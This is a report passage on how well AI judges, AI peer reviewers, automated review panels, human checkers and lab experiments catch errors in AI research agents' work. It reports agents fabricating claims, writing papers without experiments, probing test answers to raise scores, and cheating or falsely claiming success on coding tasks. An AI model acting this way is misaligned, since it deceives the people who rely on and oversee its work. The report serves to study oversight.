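
One strong judge was far more useful than five weak ones, even though the weak judges' errors were more independent of each other. Combining three strong judges raised accuracy by only about one percentage point over their average. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three models averaged 71 per cent accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68 per cent accurate.

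The high correlation may partly reflect mistakes in the benchmark. If its answer key is wrong for a few pairs, three good judges will all seem to make the same errors, and these apparent errors affect the correlation more when the judges make few real ones. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones improved the vote slightly, but some of that gain may come from having an odd number of judges, because the researchers counted ties as wrong.

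In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that AI reviewers and real peer reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists considered 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the best human. All three models made false or unclear criticisms more often than the best human did. The scientists judged 82 to 86 per cent of the models' criticisms correct, compared with 92 per cent of the best human's.

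The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have helped the models, since people wrote about nine on average and could include minor points. The models could also open the papers' code and run programs. One AI reviewer ran a paper's method on a difficult case and showed that it crashed.

The AI reviewers repeated each other more than people did. When every criticism from one reviewer was paired with every criticism from another, about 21 per cent of the pairs made the same point for AI reviewers, compared with about 3 per cent for people. These figures exaggerate the difference because the AI reviewers' lists were shorter, and shorter lists have a higher share of matching pairs for the same overlap. Two identical lists of four different criticisms match in 4 of 16 pairs (25 per cent), while two identical lists of nine match in 9 of 81 (11 per cent). After allowing for length, the AI reviewers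 overlapped roughly three times as much as people did.

One AI reviewer raised about 27 per cent of the points in a human review, about as many as a second person would. Three AI reviewers together raised 46 per cent. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82 per cent of these were correct. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore lose little variety, but replacing all three would lose about half of the specific points that people raise.

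*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an automated panel makes the decision. Six research systems wrote papers on the topics of eight award-winning conference papers. Three AI reviewers assessed the 37 papers that were long enough, and the process accepted ten. Each of the ten then received three reviews from human experts, who mostly recommended rejection or were close to doing so. The experts found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 per cent of their evaluations.

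The correlation between the AI and human reviewers' overall ratings was 0.29, but with only ten papers the true figure could be from about −0.4 to 0.8. The two groups agreed much more closely on soundness (0.77) and on the importance of the contribution (0.84). The experts knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. They did not review the rejected papers, so nobody knows whether the panel rejected better ones. The research systems also used old models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini.

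Expert readers can miss fabrication too. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, yet the experts found fabricated or unsupported claims in only a third of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate for any system they reviewed.

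## What can people and outside tests add, and what do they cost?

People who judge a paper only by reading it can miss fabricated results, much as AI reviewers do. People contribute more when they know or measure something that the agent's account leaves out. For a scientific hypothesis, the most thorough outside check is usually an experiment. Published experiments on agents' proposals have had encouraging results, but they are small, and laboratories can't run experiments nearly as fast as agents write hypotheses.

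### What makes a check independent

Suppose a manager at the company reads the agent's message about the letter-sorter and approves the change. The message includes the count of 446 correct letters but not the fifteen discarded changes. Even a careful manager couldn't tell from the message whether the score came from luck or a real improvement, and would approve the change either way. The approval therefore adds almost no evidence that the change helped.

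A check is independent when its errors don't depend on the agent that made the choice or on the data that agent used. Fresh letters help because the agent didn't use them to choose. A different kind of test can reveal errors that more data of the same kind would miss. For example, a clerk who reads the letters on which the old and new programs disagree might notice that the new one relies on a web form that most complainants used.

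The checker should also have no stake in the answer. A manager who has promised savings may want the change to succeed. A stake can also bias the checker against the agent. When researchers graded agents' answers to the researchers' own unpublished research questions, they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves.

People are often good at checking accounts of their own work. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists compared summaries of their own papers with what they had done. Only 0.3 per cent called the summary of their paper's context a hallucination, and 1.4 per cent said the same of the extracted hypotheses. But the scientists also rated hypotheses about their papers for novelty, feasibility and likely truth. They had a stake in these ratings, because some of the hypotheses came from their own papers and others from AI.

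### Where checking is easy and where it is hard

After their April experiment, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They did not publish hours for either task, but the claim is plausible because the methods combined familiar components and anyone with the code could rerun them and measure the result.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that agents could produce compelling AI safety research with systematic errors that nobody notices, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

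The argument depends on the type of task. "Crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while "fuzzy" tasks do not. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily. For example, they can recognise a bus in a picture, though few could define exactly what makes the picture show one. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether a set of honesty tests shows that a more capable model will be honest may be one of them.

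Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors may be harder to spot than human ones. Agents may make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They may produce more work than people can read carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. Training agents to win human approval also tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they miss.

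An invented example shows how this last effect weakens later reviews. Suppose a work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and each review catches 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The first review finds 82 of the 100 errors. The second finds 9 of the remaining 18, and the third fewer than 2 of the remaining 9. A reviewer who finds almost nothing in the third round could easily conclude that the work is nearly free of errors, although about seven remain, almost all subtle.

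Combining results is another fuzzy task. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of ten studies has a 30 per cent chance of missing the danger. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and they would all miss the danger if it were wrong, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10 per cent. So even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly, the combined conclusion could be far too confident.

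This argument is about future systems, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but not that people can't detect it, since the evaluators did.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic limit their claim to problems with a measurable outcome, and they expect agents optimised only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues at the Institute treat that kind of experiment as an early stage of automation, in which people still make the important judgements. Wen and colleagues are probably right about whether a training method raises accuracy on new data. Bowkis and colleagues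 have the stronger case on whether that accuracy measures anything that matters for safety, and on what many such results show together.

Even on a measurable task, understanding a method is easier than establishing that the score came from it. Some of the April agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Someone who read only the description of the training method could understand it completely without learning that the agents had done this.

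Discovering a mistake late also does more harm in some fields than in others. If the letter-sorter is bad, the company will probably hear from neglected customers within weeks and can switch back. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, after experiments counted against it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't safely rely on later correction when the mistake is deploying a dangerous AI system.

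### Whether people catch wrong recommendations

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of it in a medical informatics journal in 2012. Bowkis and colleagues cite that review when they warn that people who have to check large amounts of AI-generated work quickly will catch fewer mistakes.

A direct test for research agents would give people a mix of right and wrong recommendations and count how many of the wrong ones they accept, with and without explanations. Neither Anthropic's researchers nor the Institute's ran such a test. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version that uses tasks which specialists find easy to judge and other people find hard. Researchers could treat the specialists' verdicts as the right answers and measure which kinds of help bring other people's verdicts closer to them.

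Google DeepMind wants agents to show their reasoning, cite their evidence and state their uncertainty, so that scientists can step in when something is wrong. This should help when it gives them something to check, such as the list of letters on which two classifiers disagree. An explanation that only makes the recommendation sound reasonable may do harm, because an agent that has misinterpreted its results will explain them as fluently as one that has interpreted them correctly.

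Longer explanations can also contain more errors. Vivek Natarajan of the Co-Scientist team warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output, and finding it may take deep expertise. If an explanation makes 40 claims and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent.

### Laboratory tests

The result of a test on cells doesn't depend on how persuasively an idea is explained. The table shows the results of laboratory tests of drug ideas from Co-Scientist and Robin. They come from *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), and Ghareeb and colleagues.

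| Project | Agent's proposals | What people tested | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, with expert guidance | 30 top-ranked drugs | 5 that oncologists picked | 3 worked | Cells without leukaemia |
| Leukaemia, without expert guidance | A ranked list of drugs | Top 3, after expert review | 1 worked | Cells without leukaemia |
| Liver scarring | 3 biological targets | All 3 | 2 worked | 2 targets picked by a scientist, neither of which worked |
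| Eye disease, first round | 30 drugs | Top 5 | 1 led to further work | Cells given only the solvent |
| Eye disease, second round | A new list of drugs | 10 | 1 clear leader | Cells given only the solvent |

Three successes out of five could owe a lot to luck, because they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. In the first test, the oncologists also picked the five drugs from the 30 for their likely effects on leukaemia, so the result reflects their judgement as well as Co-Scientist's.

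The second leukaemia test was closer to a test of the system alone, because Co-Scientist received no expert feedback. It had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this type of leukaemia. The one success, KIRA6, shows how much a result can depend on the comparison. The table gives the concentration at which KIRA6 had half its maximum effect in each type of cell, so a lower number means the cells were more sensitive to the drug.

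| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (no leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the comparison cells. But NOMO-1 cells were only slightly more sensitive, and the other two leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the comparison cells, which the drug was supposed to spare. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may suit one form of the disease, but results from four leukaemia lines are weak evidence for that.

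Results for drug combinations were also mixed. Co-Scientist proposed seven combinations, and in MOLM-13 cells the drugs in most of them worked better together than separately. In KG-1a cells, some of the drugs strengthened each other's effects and others interfered with each other.

Success in cells is also a limited guide to success in patients. Binimetinib, one of the three drugs that worked in the first test, was effective at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. Yet an earlier clinical trial found that it did little on its own for patients whose leukaemia had resisted or returned after treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but the cell experiments can't test whether it would help them.

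### Liver scarring

The liver experiment had the most informative comparison, because a person competed against the system. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist which changes in gene control might drive scarring. It suggested three drug targets, and Peltz chose two others from the literature. One of Peltz's targets had good support, since drugs against it had reduced scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment.

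The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, small clusters of human cells that imitate parts of the liver. They added a protein that causes scarring at the same time as each drug. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets blocked the scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against its third target was ineffective and toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't work.

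Three drugs already known to reduce scarring also worked in the organoids. This shows that the test can detect an effective drug, which makes the failures easier to believe.

The score of two out of three against none out of two is still weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than scientists do. Suppose that exactly two of the five targets could work and that chance alone decided who picked which. Co-Scientist would get both of the good ones with probability

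(3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 30 per cent

The experiment also compared the system that proposed the two targets with only one person. It is better evidence for the targets than for the system. Guan and colleagues note that many promising treatments for liver scarring have failed in clinical trials.

### A drug for an eye disease

Robin proposed treating dry macular degeneration by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. The success of Y-27632 in the first round partly confirmed earlier studies, which had shown that this drug helps such cells. The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ghareeb and colleagues found no earlier proposal to use it for dry macular degeneration.

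Robin's analysis agent calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a person who analysed the same data calculated a 1.75-fold increase. The person also removed background signal, but the team reports that this signal was minimal, so the extra step does not obviously explain the gap. Both analyses found an improvement, but someone deciding whether to develop the drug would want to know which figure is right.

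Robin can run ten copies of its analysis agent and combine their conclusions. This reduces random variation between runs, but the copies share a model, instructions and data, so they may all make the same mistake. The human analysis was more independent, but it used the same data, so it could not show whether the experiment itself was sound.

The comparison between the two leading drugs was not quite fair either. The team used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need other doses. The team also measured how well the cells swallowed fluorescent beads instead of the fragments of light-sensitive cells that Robin had suggested, because the beads were easier to obtain.

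A May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports further tests in cells taken from human retinas and a second candidate drug, KL001. The original announcement says the first round included ten drugs, but the preprint lists five, so that difference would need to be settled before calculating a success rate.

According to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), both teams accept that their drugs still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. A test of the agents' choices would also need to compare top-ranked drugs with bottom-ranked or randomly picked ones. If 60 per cent of top-ranked drugs worked and 30 per cent of random ones did, a laboratory would need about 42 drugs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

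### What audits and experiments cost

Checking an agent's work can easily cost more than the work itself. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that analyzing the logs of two agent runs took over a hundred hours. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in its August study, that would be about $7,500 per run. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use and finished with more than half of it left. A routine audit should cost less, because the analysis was meant to explain why the agents failed, while someone who only has to accept or reject a paper can stop at the first serious fault. But the expert graders had also spent months working on the same questions themselves, and most users of an agent couldn't buy that experience.

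Agents can now produce hypotheses easily, but testing them is still slow and expensive, a problem Google DeepMind calls the "validation bottleneck". Automated laboratories can help in some fields, but they cost a lot to build and can't make cells grow faster. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them. Google DeepMind pays for some scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist, which makes more tests possible but gives the developer a role in evaluating its own system.

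A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much a slow stage limits the whole. If a share a of a project becomes k times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Suppose ideas and analysis take 40 per cent of a project's time and laboratory work takes 60 per cent. If an agent makes the ideas and analysis a hundred times faster, the whole project becomes only 1/(0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.7, times faster. The agent can help more than this if it chooses better experiments, because the laboratory then has to run fewer of them.

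According to Google DeepMind, many scientists already struggle to get enough time in research facilities, and the growing supply of ideas from agents will make this harder. Nobody has to test every idea, but a longer list of untested hypotheses becomes a problem if weak ideas take laboratory time from better ones, or if good ideas wait so long that they lose their value.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues suggest that scientists should keep choosing the experiments while AI maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. If the record included failures, researchers could also use it to calculate how often an agent's top-ranked ideas succeed.

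### When a check is worth its price

A check is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. As a simple rule, it should go ahead when

chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided if it does > cost of the check

Suppose the company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the new letter-sorter is good. A good one would gain $10,000 and a bad one would lose $30,000, so adopting it without a check would gain $2,000 on average. Labelling and scoring 500 new letters would cost $1,000 and catch 80 per cent of bad programs. The test would therefore have a 16 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.8) of preventing a $30,000 loss. That saves $4,800 on average, well above the $1,000 cost.

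A fuller calculation subtracts what the company loses when the test wrongly rejects a good program. If that happens to 10 per cent of good programs, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × $10,000, or $800, which leaves a value of $4,000. The table compares this test with two others, again using invented figures.

| Check | Bad programs caught | Good programs rejected | Value before cost | Cost | Value after cost |
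|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's message | 5% | 5% | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| Scoring 500 new letters | 80% | 10% | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| A month's trial | 95% | 5% | $5,300 | $6,000 | −$700 |

Reading the message has no value here because the reader objects to good and bad programs equally often. After an objection, the chance that the program is good is still 80 per cent, so the company should ignore the objection. The month's trial is the most accurate check, but it costs more than it saves.

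If ten times as much were at stake, the trial would be worth $53,000 before subtracting its cost and the new letters would be worth $40,000, so the trial would become the better choice. A check can therefore be worth its cost for a large decision even if it isn't for a small one.

When laboratory time is scarce, each experiment delays others, so its value should be weighed against the time it takes. A test worth $50,000 that occupies a bench for ten weeks yields $5,000 a week, while one worth $20,000 that takes two weeks yields $10,000 a week. If they are otherwise equal, the laboratory should run the shorter one first.

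The share of bad candidates that a check would catch is often the hardest number to obtain. For a safety assessment of a powerful AI system, the possible loss is so large that the rule would justify almost any check that works, but nobody may know whether the reviewers can spot the errors that matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. The share found would give an estimate, though it would probably be too high if planted errors are easier to recognise than those that agents make by themselves.
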